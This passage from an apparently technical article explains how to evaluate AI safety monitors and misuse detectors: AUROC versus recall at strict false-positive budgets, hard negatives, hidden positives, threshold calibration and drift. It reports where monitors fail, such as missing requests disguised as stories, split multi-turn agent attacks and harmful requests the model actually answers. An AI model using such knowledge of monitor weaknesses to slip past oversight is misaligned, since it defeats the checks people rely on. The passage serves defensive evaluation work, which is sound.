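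Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues studied this problem on image and shopping data in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. They assumed that at most 10% of candidates were members and set thresholds without using the target model's own data. LiRA's precision often fell from nearly perfect to much lower, and the examples it flagged at very low false-positive rates varied considerably between training runs. Recall at a low false-positive rate was a better metric than accuracy, but anyone acting on a single flag still needs to estimate prevalence.

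### Where AUROC is still useful

AUROC is most useful early in development, when there are too few cases to measure performance near the false-positive budget. With 50 positives and 1,000 negatives, recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate depends on the score of a single negative, the one that scores second highest. AUROC compares all 50,000 positive-negative pairs, so one odd case barely affects it. A team testing probes on thirty layers of a language model can reasonably use it to discard the layers that carry no signal. An AUROC well below 0.5 is also a quick sign that somebody has swapped the labels.

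It also works well when the ROC curves do not cross. If B's positives had a standard deviation of 1, like A's, B would have an AUROC of 0.983 and would beat A at every threshold. The curves of two versions of one detector are probably less likely to cross than those of two different kinds of detector, such as a probe and a prompted language model.

AUROC may be useful as one measure of a detector meant for the first stage of a cascade. At a false-positive rate of 10%, detector A passes 89 of the 100 daily harmful conversations to the second stage, while B passes only 80.

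## Assembling the positives and negatives

An evaluator needs positives to estimate recall and negatives to estimate the false-positive rate. A random sample of live traffic can supply both, but it contains very few positives when the event is rare. In the running example, 100,000 random conversations would contain only about ten harmful ones, so a single miss would change measured recall by about ten percentage points.

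### Why the test set need not copy real prevalence

Prevalence affects neither recall nor the false-positive rate, so the evaluator can collect as many positives and negatives as possible, then use Bayes' rule to calculate precision at the real prevalence. Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmful and 100,000 harmless conversations, and the detector flags 800 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones. Precision is 99% on the test set, but with the same recall and false-positive rate it would be 44% if 1 in 10,000 conversations were harmful.

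Some researchers instead discard cases until the test set has a realistic prevalence. Pendlebury and colleagues did this for malware detectors in *TESSERACT* (2019), but Brabec and colleagues argue against it. Discarding cases this way would remove 990 of the 1,000 harmful conversations from the test set above.

Brabec and colleagues tested how discarding negatives affects the precision-recall curve, using a standard image classifier that had to find agamas, a kind of lizard, among 50,000 images. One image in 1,000 showed an agama, and they wanted the curve for a prevalence of 1 in 100. They first calculated it from all the images with Bayes' rule. Then they removed random negatives until agamas made up 1% of the remaining 5,000 images, and repeated this 30 times. The 30 curves differed considerably, even with 5,000 images in each set.

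The scatter arises because each draw keeps only a tenth of the negatives. A threshold that wrongly flags 50 negatives in the full set will flag about five in a draw, but by chance the number will vary from two to nine in most draws. If the classifier finds 40 of the 50 agamas at that threshold, the measured precision will range from 82% to 95%. Averaging over many draws, as the organizers of the esophageal cancer competition did, removes most of this noise, but applying Bayes' rule to all the data gives the answer in one step.

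### Ordinary traffic and hard negatives

The evaluator is free to choose the ratio between the classes, but not the mix within each class. The overall false-positive rate is an average over the kinds of harmless case that the detector meets:

F = Σ hₖFₖ

where hₖ is the share of kind k among the negatives and Fₖ is the false-positive rate on that kind. If the shares in the test set are wrong, F will be wrong too, even if every label is correct.

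Kramár and colleagues therefore report separate rates for four pools of harmless prompts:

- ordinary short prompts, which in the test set are all about coding;
- ordinary long prompts, which they made by adding whole software repositories to the same coding questions, for an average of more than 900,000 tokens;
- hard negatives that security experts selected, such as a request to explain how attackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017;
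- multi-turn hard negatives, which are synthetic conversations that develop like an attack but never become malicious.

These are the false-positive rates of five of their detectors:

| Detector | Ordinary, short | Ordinary, long | Hard negatives | Multi-turn hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13% |
| The probe they chose for further study | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 11% |
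| Basic attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10% | 3.3% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 1.1% | 82% | 6.0% | 9.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash flags hard negatives about 50 times as often as ordinary short prompts. (Small differences between detectors on the hard negatives mean little, since the published percentages fit pools of only 149 prompts and 61 conversations.)

The MultiMax probe has 20 heads that each score every token in the prompt. The probe adds up the highest score from each head. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, each head has far more chances to find a token that happens to score high, so harmless prompts also get high totals. The long prompts contain the same questions as the short ones, so the jump from 1.1% to 82% must come from the added code. Testing only short prompts would not have revealed this problem.

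The basic attention probe has the opposite problem. It raised no false alarms on long prompts but missed 88% of the attacks hidden in long prompts. Each new pool of negatives needs a matching pool of positives, because a detector that flags almost nothing will look perfect on negatives alone.

Combining ordinary prompts and hard negatives would produce a false-positive rate that depends mostly on their proportions. If hard negatives make up 1% of harmless traffic, Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall false-positive rate is 0.99 × 0.3% + 0.01 × 14%, or about 0.44%. On a test set with equal numbers of each, it would be about 7%.

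The headline false-positive rate should be measured on ordinary traffic, a random sample of the harmless cases the service receives. The false-positive budget limits the number of false alarms in deployment, and only a rate from such a sample can be multiplied by daily traffic to predict that number. A random sample also contains hard negatives in their natural proportion. Kramár and colleagues' ordinary pool excludes cybersecurity questions, so 0.3% probably slightly underestimates the rate for all harmless traffic. For a service that sells to security firms, ordinary traffic consists of hard negatives, so the headline rate would be much higher.

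A false-positive rate on hard negatives cannot be the headline metric because it depends on how difficult the chosen examples are. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports a false-positive rate of 1.5% on harmless chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam for language models, and 26% on harmless chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level exam. Neither rate measures how often the system would block a typical user.

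Evaluators still need the hard negatives, reported separately, to see how often a detector flags people whose legitimate work resembles an attack. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained probes on five language models to separate plainly harmful requests from everyday instructions, and set the thresholds to catch about 95% of the harmful ones. On broad test data, the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.996. Schwarz then tested them on 70 pairs of requests, each containing one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic. The probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

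The same probes rarely flagged prompts from XSTest, a popular set of 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words ("how do I kill a Python process"). A team that used only XSTest for its hard negatives would have concluded that its detector could distinguish dangerous words from dangerous requests. These probes were trained on only 100 examples of each class, and their thresholds were set to meet a recall target instead of a false-positive budget, so production detectors may do much better. But the difference between the two sets of hard negatives is a good reason to test on more than one.

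The ordinary pool has to come from real users. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) tests a detector of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a language model into breaking its safety rules. The detector's AUROC was above 0.97 when the harmless conversations were synthetic, but about 0.75 when they were real ones from WildChat. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations flagged 91% of the real ones. Public data are a far better substitute for a service's own traffic than conversations written by a model, but they are still imperfect. Anthropic's refusal rates on WildChat, for example, differed from its rates in production.

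### Harmful cases in the harmless pool

Real traffic has a drawback of its own, which is that some of it is harmful. Hardly anyone can afford to label 100,000 conversations by hand, so evaluators often treat the whole sample as negative. If a share u of the pool is really positive, the detector flags a share R of those cases and a share F of the rest:

measured rate = uR + (1 − u)F

In the running example, u is 0.01%, R is 80% and F is 0.01%. The measured rate is therefore 0.008% + 0.01% = 0.018%, almost double the true rate. The size of the error depends on how strict the threshold is, as these measured rates show for a recall of 80%:

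| True false-positive rate | 1 hidden positive in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.08% | 1.008% | 1.001% |
| 0.1% | 0.18% | 0.108% | 0.101% |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.018% | 0.011% |

Hidden positives hardly matter at the customary rate of 1%, which may be why few papers on detectors address them. They barely affect AUROC either. By a formula in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017), one hidden positive in 10,000 would lower an AUROC of 0.96 by less than 0.0001.

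Hidden positives also make good detectors look worse than they are. A perfect detector would flag all of the hidden positives and none of the true negatives, and its measured false-positive rate would still be 0.01%.

An evaluator who uses the pool to set a threshold will set it too high. Suppose the pool has 100,000 conversations, including ten harmful ones the evaluator doesn't know about, and the false-positive budget is 0.01%, which allows ten flags. At the right threshold, the detector flags ten harmless conversations and eight harmful ones. The evaluator counts all 18 as false alarms and raises the threshold until only ten flags remain. With the running example's operating points (and a straight line between them on a logarithmic plot), about three of those ten flags are harmless and seven are harmful. The true false-positive rate is then 0.003% instead of 0.01%, and recall has fallen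 from 80% to 70%. On the live service, the detector would raise about 70 fewer false alarms a day and miss ten more harmful conversations. An operator who considers a miss as bad as 1,000 false alarms would be worse off.

Jain and colleagues correct the measured rate with the same formula that converts a live service's flag rate into a false-positive rate, using u as the prevalence. The correction works well when uR is small compared with the measured rate. Here the two are of similar size, so a modest error in u makes the corrected rate badly wrong. With a measured rate of 0.018%, guessing that u is 1 in 20,000 gives a false-positive rate of 0.014%, while guessing 1 in 5,000 gives 0.002%.

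The correction also needs the detector's recall on the hidden positives, which may differ from its recall on the known ones. *Assessing binary classifiers using only positive and unlabeled data* (2015) derives bounds on the false-positive rate, but it assumes that the known positives are a random sample of all positives. In AI safety, known positives are often attacks that experts were asked to write, which may look quite different from real users' harmful requests.

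Reading the highest-scoring "negatives" is a better remedy, and it takes little work. Only cases above the threshold count as false alarms, so someone can read the pool in descending order of score and remove each real positive. To set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of at most 0.01% on 100,000 conversations, the reader has to confirm the 11 highest-scoring harmless ones. With about eight harmful conversations mixed in, that means reading about 19. The two harmful conversations with low scores stay in the pool, but they change the denominator by only two in 100,000.

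A few precautions make the review fair:

- The reader should not see the scores, and should apply the same definition of harm that the positives had to meet.
- When comparing detectors, the reader should go through the top cases of every detector. Otherwise the one whose flags got a second look has an unfair advantage.
- Harmful conversations that turn up should leave the test altogether. The detector's own high scores brought them to light, so adding them to the positives would inflate its recall.

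*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains why having a language model label the whole pool goes wrong for rare classes. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule, and the labeling model has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about half of the violations it reports are not violations. On the pool of 100,000 conversations, the same model would remove nine of the ten harmful conversations along with about 100 harmless ones. Those 100 would probably be the most suspicious-looking of the harmless conversations, which the detector is also likely to flag, so removing them would make the measured false-positive rate too low. Nearly half of the 19 top-scoring conversations are harmful, so an occasional labeling error among them does little damage.

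Reviewing a detector's apparent false positives can show that many are correct detections. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) studies language models that check whether an answer agrees with its source documents. People reviewed 25 apparent false positives and found no genuine false alarms. In 22 cases the model had found a real error, two were labeling mistakes and one was unclear. The discrepancy arose because the labels recorded only whether an answer repeated one planted falsehood, while the models were looking for any error.

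*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined eight randomly chosen false positives and found that one, labeled benign, was a request to build software that hijacks a vehicle's controls. Eight cases are too few to estimate how common such mistakes are, as the paper acknowledges, but they show that the benign examples had not been fully cleaned.

Reading the examples does not settle their labels when people cannot tell the classes apart. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram, a detector of machine-written text, flagged about 15% of supposedly human research abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Some are false alarms, and some are probably by authors who used a language model without saying so. Abstracts from before such tools existed would be safe negatives, although they may differ from recent ones in other ways.

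### Which positives the recall describes

Recall is also an average over kinds of case, so it holds only for the mix of positives in the test. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further study had these recalls:

| Kind of attack | Recall |
|---|---|
| Short requests written or selected by experts | 91% |
| Requests hidden in very long prompts | 97% |
| Conversations that turn malicious over several turns | 74% |
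| Known jailbreaks applied to short requests | 98% |
| Requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised as stories | 58% |

A single recall figure could fall anywhere between 58% and 98%, depending on the proportions of each kind of attack. The number of test prompts of each kind is a poor guide to those proportions. The researchers list 17,108 test prompts with known jailbreaks, because they could apply a list of tricks to every short request, but only 431 disguised as stories. If they had pooled all the prompts, the easiest kind of attack would have dominated the result. Nobody knows what mix real attackers will use, especially once they learn which kind works, so the evaluator should report recall for each kind.

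Positives can have wrong labels too. If 10% of the "harmful" test cases are actually harmless, a detector with 80% recall will have a measured recall of about 72%, since at a strict threshold it flags almost none of the mislabeled cases. The disguised requests were especially likely to be mislabeled, because rewriting a request as a story can remove the harm. Kramár and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if an automated judge found the model's response at least as harmful as the answer a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request.

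Even with correct labels, some positives matter more than others. A filter in front of a chatbot prevents harm only when the chatbot would have answered. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Sripad Karne measured recall separately on the requests that a model answered. Karne used 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, each in three versions from indirect to blunt, and sampled eight responses to every version from Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT. A request counted as answered if the model complied at least once. Seven monitors scored the same requests, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts (a second harmless pool gave similar results).

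For the indirect versions, of which the model answered 340 and refused 307, the results were:

| Monitor | AUROC | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
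| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |

The first four monitors read the text of the request, and the last three read Gemma's internal activity. Every monitor caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones, in this version and the other two. AUROC barely reflected this gap. The attention probe had a higher AUROC than gpt-oss-safeguard but caught less than half as many of the answered requests. For the more direct versions, all seven AUROCs were at least 0.94, but some monitors still caught under 40% of the answered requests.

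The possibility that these requests were not really harmful explains only a small part of the gap. The model refused 344 requests in their bluntest form but answered them in a softer one. For 297 of these (86%), two automated graders both judged at least one answer harmful. If the other 14% were harmless, a perfect monitor could still have caught 86%, and the best one caught 55%.

Ordinary benchmarks hide the problem because the model refuses most of their requests. Gemma answered only 60 of the 647 requests in their original wording. Suppose the chatbot in the running example would likewise refuse the request in 90 of the day's 100 harmful conversations on its own. A detector that catches 76 of those 90 and 4 of the other 10 has 80% recall, but it stops only four harmful answers a day.

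Karne's claim that catching a request the model would refuse anyway adds nothing is true only of a filter that just blocks answers. An operator who investigates accounts would want to know about a user who has asked for help with a weapon ten times and been refused each time. The operator of a blocking filter should report recall on answered requests as the main figure, and measure it again whenever the underlying model changes, because a new model will answer a different set of requests.

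### Flags that come in time

An AI agent can do harm halfway through a long task, and a flag raised afterwards can't prevent that harm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gives a monitor credit only if its first flag falls inside a "harm window". The window opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes with the action that achieves the attacker's goal. In one example, at message 25 the agent commits to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it emails the stolen passwords to the attacker. A first flag at message 71 is too late. A first flag at message 1 also gets no credit, because the agent has not yet done anything wrong and stopping it would be needlessly disruptive.

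The rule makes a large difference for attacks in which a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps. These are results for four ways of prompting the same monitoring model, Gemma 4, with false alarms on at most 10% of harmless conversations:

| What the monitor judges | Recall | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, on its own | 78% | 33% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 96% | 17% |
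| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages that another prompt has extracted | 93% | 50% |

Each figure uses the threshold that gave the best result on the test data, so the figures overstate the monitors' performance. The monitor with the highest recall has the worst timing.

Almost all of the lost credit comes from flags that were too early, so these monitors would have stopped most of the attacks. Giving early flags no credit is debatable. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 of them and found that most were on preparatory steps, and only one came before anything harmful had appeared. The start of the window is also uncertain. Language models chose it, and two of them picked the same message in only 67.5% of the 40 conversations checked. Opening the window four messages sooner raised the credit of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points.

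The share of attacks flagged at any point before the window closes is more useful to an operator who mainly wants to prevent harm. Reporting early, timely and late flags separately lets readers apply either rule. Early flags may still mean the monitor is reacting to the topic of a conversation instead of the agent's behavior, so its false-positive rate on hard negatives is worth checking.

Pramod and colleagues built a set of hard negatives by copying harmful conversations up to the first harmful step and then having the agent refuse. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. Pramod and colleagues count those flags as false alarms, whereas Karne counts a refused request as a positive. A conversation that ends in refusal is a negative if the detector is meant to stop an agent from doing harm and a positive if it is meant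 to find malicious users, so an evaluator has to decide what the detector is for before sorting cases.

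## Fixing the threshold and checking that it holds

The operator of a live detector has to choose its threshold before seeing the cases it will score. A good evaluation likewise sets the threshold on one group of negatives, then measures how the detector performs at that threshold on cases that weren't used to choose it.

### Calibrate, freeze, test

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 harmful conversations and 200,000 harmless ones, the developer trained the detector on none of them, and the false-positive budget is 0.01%. The procedure is:

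1. Split the harmless conversations at random into a calibration pool of 100,000, which serves only to set the threshold, and a test pool of 100,000. The harmful conversations all go into the test, since the threshold doesn't depend on them.
2. Score the calibration pool and set the threshold at the 11th-highest score, so that ten conversations (0.01%) score above it.
3. Freeze the threshold, and record it with the exact version of the detector.
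4. Run the detector on the test pool and the harmful conversations, and count the flags.
5. Report the false-positive rate on the test pool next to the rate the threshold was meant to give.

The 0.01% is the nominal false-positive rate, which the evaluator aimed for. If the detector flags 14 of the 100,000 benign test conversations, its realized rate is 0.014%. If it also flags 810 of the harmful conversations, the result is 81% recall at a nominal rate of 0.01% and a realized rate of 0.014%. A confidence interval can show how much of the difference between the two rates may be due to chance.

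If an evaluator finds the 0.014% false positive rate too high and raises the threshold slightly in response, the test pool becomes a second calibration pool. The new threshold then needs to be tested on new negatives.

### Reading recall off the test set

Many evaluations don't use a calibration pool. The evaluator draws the ROC curve of the test set, finds the point where the false-positive rate is 0.01% and reads off the recall. Like NIST's minimum cost, this recall describes how well the scores separate the two classes, but nobody could have deployed the threshold because it was chosen using the test set's labels.

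This shortcut often gets recall about right. A threshold set on one random sample of harmless conversations is as good a guess as one set on another sample of the same size, so average recall should be the same. But the result doesn't show how far the false-positive rate would stray from the limit on new cases, because the threshold was chosen to make the rate match the limit on this sample.

Pramod and colleagues report both kinds of result in their October 2026 benchmark. One set uses the best thresholds on the test data, with a false-positive budget of 10%. For the other, they redrew the split of the harmless conversations 500 times, each time setting the threshold on a tenth of them and measuring the results on the rest. For the attacks that users break into innocent-looking steps, that tenth was 58 conversations.

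For those attacks, the average recall of the monitors was the same either way to within 0.2 percentage points. The share of attacks with a first flag inside the harm window was a different matter. It was about 12 points lower with held-out thresholds, both when Gemma 4 did the monitoring and when Qwen3.6 did. These are the Gemma 4 results for four ways of prompting the monitor:

| What the monitor judges | First flag in the window, best threshold on the test data | First flag in the window, held-out thresholds |
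|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, on its own | 33% | 33% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 17% | 4% |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 43% | 26% |
| Suspicious passages that another prompt has extracted | 50% | 36% |

The ranking changes too, since the monitor that reads only the latest message moves from third place to second.

Pramod and colleagues call the gap "a threshold-rule effect rather than overfitting of detection". Recall can only fall as the threshold rises, so the best threshold for recall is always the loosest one within the budget, and calibration gives nearly the same one. But a stricter threshold can improve timing by removing a flag that came too early, so that the first remaining flag falls inside the window. The search on the test data could pick a stricter threshold for this reason, while the held-out rule always targeted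 10%.

The explanation is convincing and suggests that some of the gap is avoidable. An operator who cared about timing could set aside some harmful conversations as well and choose the threshold with the best timing on those. The 12-point gap is still a good reason to be careful with any metric that can both rise and fall as the threshold moves, such as F1 or expected cost, because a search over thresholds will find a peak that may not be there in new data.

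The realized false-positive rates averaged just under 11% over the 500 splits, but on a single split they ranged from 1.3% to 13%. The Qwen3.6 monitor with the 1.3% rate had only 54% recall, compared with 86% at the threshold that suited the test data. With 58 calibration conversations, chance alone would typically move a 10% rate by about four percentage points either way.

### A threshold with a guarantee

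A larger calibration pool reduces this scatter, but the true false-positive rate still exceeds the budget about half the time. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, set a threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on each of 1,000 artificial datasets of 1,000 cases. They had chosen the score distributions, so they could calculate the true rates, and only about half were below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several parts of the data, did no better. In the procedure above, with ten of 100,000 calibration conversations over the threshold, the chance that the true rate exceeds 0.01% is 58%.

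Their remedy is to choose a higher score from the same sorted list. Suppose the threshold is the kth-highest of n calibration scores, and the detector flags only scores above it. The chance of exceeding a false-positive rate of α is then

P(true rate > α) = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k − 1)

To prove this, let t be the score that exactly a share α of all harmless cases exceed. The detector exceeds the budget only if its threshold is below t, which happens when fewer than k of the calibration scores are above t. Each calibration score is above t with probability α, so the number of scores above t is binomial. The evaluator picks the largest k that keeps the chance of exceeding the budget below, say, 5%. The argument does not depend on the type of detector or the shape of its score distribution.

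Even the strictest choice, k = 1, needs a certain number of negatives. The threshold is then the highest score in the pool, and the chance of breaking the budget is (1 − α)^n. Keeping that to 5% requires

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

which comes to 59 negatives for a budget of 5%, 299 for 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. With fewer, no threshold taken from the calibration scores can give 95% confidence.

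A pool of the minimum size is expensive in recall, because the threshold has to be so high. This table shows the cost for a budget of 0.01%, using the running example's operating points with straight lines between them on a logarithmic plot:

| Calibration negatives | Calibration scores allowed above the threshold | Average true false-positive rate | Approximate recall at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
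| 29,956 | 0 | 0.003% | 70% |
| 100,000 | 4 | 0.005% | 74% |
| 300,000 | 20 | 0.007% | 77% |
| 1,000,000 | 83 | 0.008% | 78% |

With 100,000 negatives, the guarantee lowers recall from 80% to about 74%, so the service would miss six more harmful conversations a day. The guarantee makes sense if the budget is a hard limit, such as a promise to customers. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the operator should instead aim to meet the budget on average and accept that the true rate may be a little higher.

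Other ways to get a guarantee suit rare events less well. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, remove the minimum sample size by assuming that the data in each class follow a normal distribution. They were addressing problems like a lung-cancer dataset with only 31 patients in the smaller class, which is below the minimum even for a 5% budget. At a budget of 0.01%, the assumption has to hold far out in the tail, where there are hardly any cases to check it against.

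*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses a bound that holds for every threshold at once. With n calibration negatives, the true false-positive rate is at most the nominal rate plus √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100,000 negatives and δ = 5%, the added margin is 0.43 percentage points. That is tolerable for a nominal rate of 5%, but it is 43 times a nominal rate of 0.01%.

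### When new traffic differs from the calibration pool

All these guarantees assume that the calibration cases and future cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. A random split makes the two halves alike, so a good realized rate on the test half does not show that the threshold will hold next month or on another service. Testing that requires negatives from a later period or a different source.

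In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne tested whether seven monitors' thresholds held on a second dataset. Thresholds that flagged 1% of the harmless WildChat prompts flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of a pool built the same way from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of real chatbot conversations. When Karne instead set the thresholds to flag 1% of the LMSYS prompts, they flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat prompts.

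Both pools came from real users and went through the same filters, so they match about as closely as an evaluator can expect with public data. But the WildChat pool was 46% English and the LMSYS pool 79%, and redaction marks replaced personal details in 28% of the LMSYS prompts. Karne had removed conversations marked as toxic, but some harmful prompts may have remained, so a few of the extra flags could be correct.

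The choice of pool had a large effect on misses among the 344 harmful requests that the chatbot answered only in a softer wording:

| Monitor | Missed with the WildChat threshold | Missed with the LMSYS threshold |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 162 | 270 |
| WildGuard | 177 | 258 |
| Qwen3Guard | 245 | 330 |
| Attention probe | 259 | 328 |
| Latent Guard | 261 | 283 |
| Linear probe | 270 | 326 |
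| Llama Guard 3 | 321 | 330 |

Qwen3Guard caught 99 of the requests with one threshold and 14 with the other, though both thresholds have a nominal false-positive rate of 1%. Changing thresholds also moved Latent Guard from fifth place to third. Recall "at a 1% false-positive rate" therefore means little unless the pool used to set the threshold is also reported.

Real traffic makes a better calibration pool than prompts that researchers collect or write for a dataset. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested five jailbreak detectors on each of four language models, with thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On real users' prompts from WildChat, the false positive rate was above 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. On ToxicChat, another set of real users' prompts, one detector, MTK,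 flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts, depending on the model.

With so few calibration prompts, chance could push a 5% rate up to about 9%, but most of the rates were higher than that. MTK also had a lower realized rate with thresholds from equally small samples of ToxicChat, so the small size of the Dolly sample was not the main cause of the high rates. Thresholds transferred more reliably between ToxicChat and WildChat, though not exactly.

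The loose thresholds had made the detectors look better than they were. On Llama-2, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of prompts across twelve kinds of attack with the Dolly threshold, but 57% with one from ToxicChat. For one kind of attack, recall rose from 11% to 100% as the realized false-positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%. The prompts in that set all make the same request with different suffixes, so their scores are similar and a small change in the threshold can affect nearly all of them. An evaluator who reports only the nominal 5% could get either 11% or 100% recall.

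A threshold that produces no false alarms during calibration can still produce many on new cases from a different distribution. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails for AI agents, a threshold produced no alarms on 192 harmless calibration cases for either of two models. If new cases had come from the same distribution, the order-statistic rule would have put the false-alarm rate below about 1.6% with 95% confidence. But the new cases had different request templates and source formats, and the guardrail flagged 7.8% of them for one model and 35.9% for the other. For the first model, the higher threshold also reduced the number of real problems caught from 11 of 19 to 1.

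### Why strict budgets are more fragile

Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution, and on a new service they all rise by half a standard deviation. The false-positive rate of a frozen threshold then changes as follows:

| Nominal rate | Realized rate after the shift | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 2.5 |
| 1% | 3.4% | 3.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 4.8 |
| 0.01% | 0.064% | 6.4 |

A stricter budget puts the threshold further out in the tail, where the share of cases above it changes faster, so studies at 1% and 5% may understate how badly a threshold for 0.01% will transfer. The error can also go in the other direction. When Anthropic calibrated on WildChat, its systems refused less in production.

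If the harmful scores rise by the same half a standard deviation, AUROC doesn't change, and neither does the recall read off the new dataset's ROC curve. An evaluator who sets a new threshold on each test dataset will therefore report no change, while the service with its fixed threshold raises over six times as many false alarms.

*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* shows that resetting a threshold on new data can hide how poorly the old one transfers. Detectors with thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate on one dataset had rates as high as 79% on another. When the thresholds were reset using the second dataset's own harmless cases, every configuration met its target because, as the paper explains, the same cases were used to set and test the thresholds. The detectors would need labeled data from each new setting before they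 could be used there.

A results table that covers several datasets should therefore use one frozen threshold and give the realized rate for each dataset. Separate thresholds are legitimate if the live system can distinguish the groups when it scores a case. For instance, a prompt's length is known in advance, so an operator could give very long prompts their own threshold, which might have lowered the rate for the probe that flagged 82% of them. Each threshold needs its own calibration pool, and the evaluation should choose between thresholds by the same rule as the live system.

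### Scores with too few values

Some detectors can't reach the target rate. When a language model rates each conversation in whole numbers from 1 to 10, there are only ten thresholds, and the false-positive rate jumps from one to the next. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave whole-number ratings in the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues. With the prompt about the intent of the whole conversation, flagging ratings of 9 and above produced a false-positive rate of 13.7% on split-up attacks, while flagging only 10s produced no false positives.

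With a budget of 10%, the Haiku monitor had to use the stricter threshold, and its recall was 55%. Every other model with the same prompt reached at least 88%, although Haiku's AUROC was about the same as theirs. The rating scale probably explains most of the difference, since Haiku used none of its budget.

The problem is worse when many harmless cases get the top score. If a detector gives a 10 to a share φ of harmless cases, its false-positive rate can be zero or at least φ, but nothing in between. One Gemma 4 monitor gave the top score to 63% of harmless conversations in the prompt-injection test. All of those conversations contained an injected instruction that the agent had ignored, and the monitor reacted to the instruction. At a budget of 2%, five of the six main Gemma 4 results had no usable threshold.

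In the running example, suppose 300 of 100,000 harmless conversations score 10. The lowest possible false positive rate above zero is then 0.3%, which is thirty times the budget. The operator could flag one in thirty of the conversations that score 10, chosen at random, but would miss 29 of every 30 harmful conversations with that score.

Getting finer scores is better. Pramod and colleagues averaged five ratings for the models they ran themselves, which allows 46 values instead of 10. This helps only if the ratings vary, since a model that gives the same conversation a 10 every time will still average 10. Another option is the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe", but probabilities can bunch up too. Karne found that the 1% threshold for gpt-oss-safeguard was within a hundred-millionth of 1, so numerical noise decided some verdicts. Between 17% and 25% of verdicts changed from one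 run to the next, so Karne had to take a majority vote of three runs. Nominal rates of 5% and 10% came out as 4.0% and 7.2%. Storing the log-odds instead of the probability would keep more of the differences between scores near 1, but it would not remove randomness in the model's reasoning.

Because scores can tie, it is also important to say whether the detector flags cases at the threshold or only above it. With Haiku's ratings and a threshold of 9, the false-positive rate is zero if only scores above 9 are flagged and 13.7% if scores of 9 are flagged too. The order-statistic guarantee still holds with ties if the detector flags only scores above the threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) also flags scores at the threshold, so it sets the threshold to the lowest score that at most 1% of the calibration negatives reach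 or exceed. If there is no such score, the detector flags nothing.

### When to recalibrate

A detector needs a new threshold after any change to the detector itself or to a model whose internal activity it reads. Shire and Kim trained probes to recognize harmful prompts, set each threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, and replaced the underlying language model with an updated one. Across 18 such tests on 16 public updates, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one.

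The largest increase in the rate, from 1.0% to 15.1%, came from replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with the version trained to follow instructions. That change lowered AUROC only from 0.917 to 0.911. AUROC changed by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18 tests, so a team that checked only AUROC after each update would have missed these increases.

The one large decrease is more worrying. An update to the instruction-following Mistral model cut false alarms to about a twentieth of their previous rate, but it also cut recall from 74% to 37%. Lost recall is easy to overlook because users complain when a detector blocks harmless requests, but not when it misses harmful ones.

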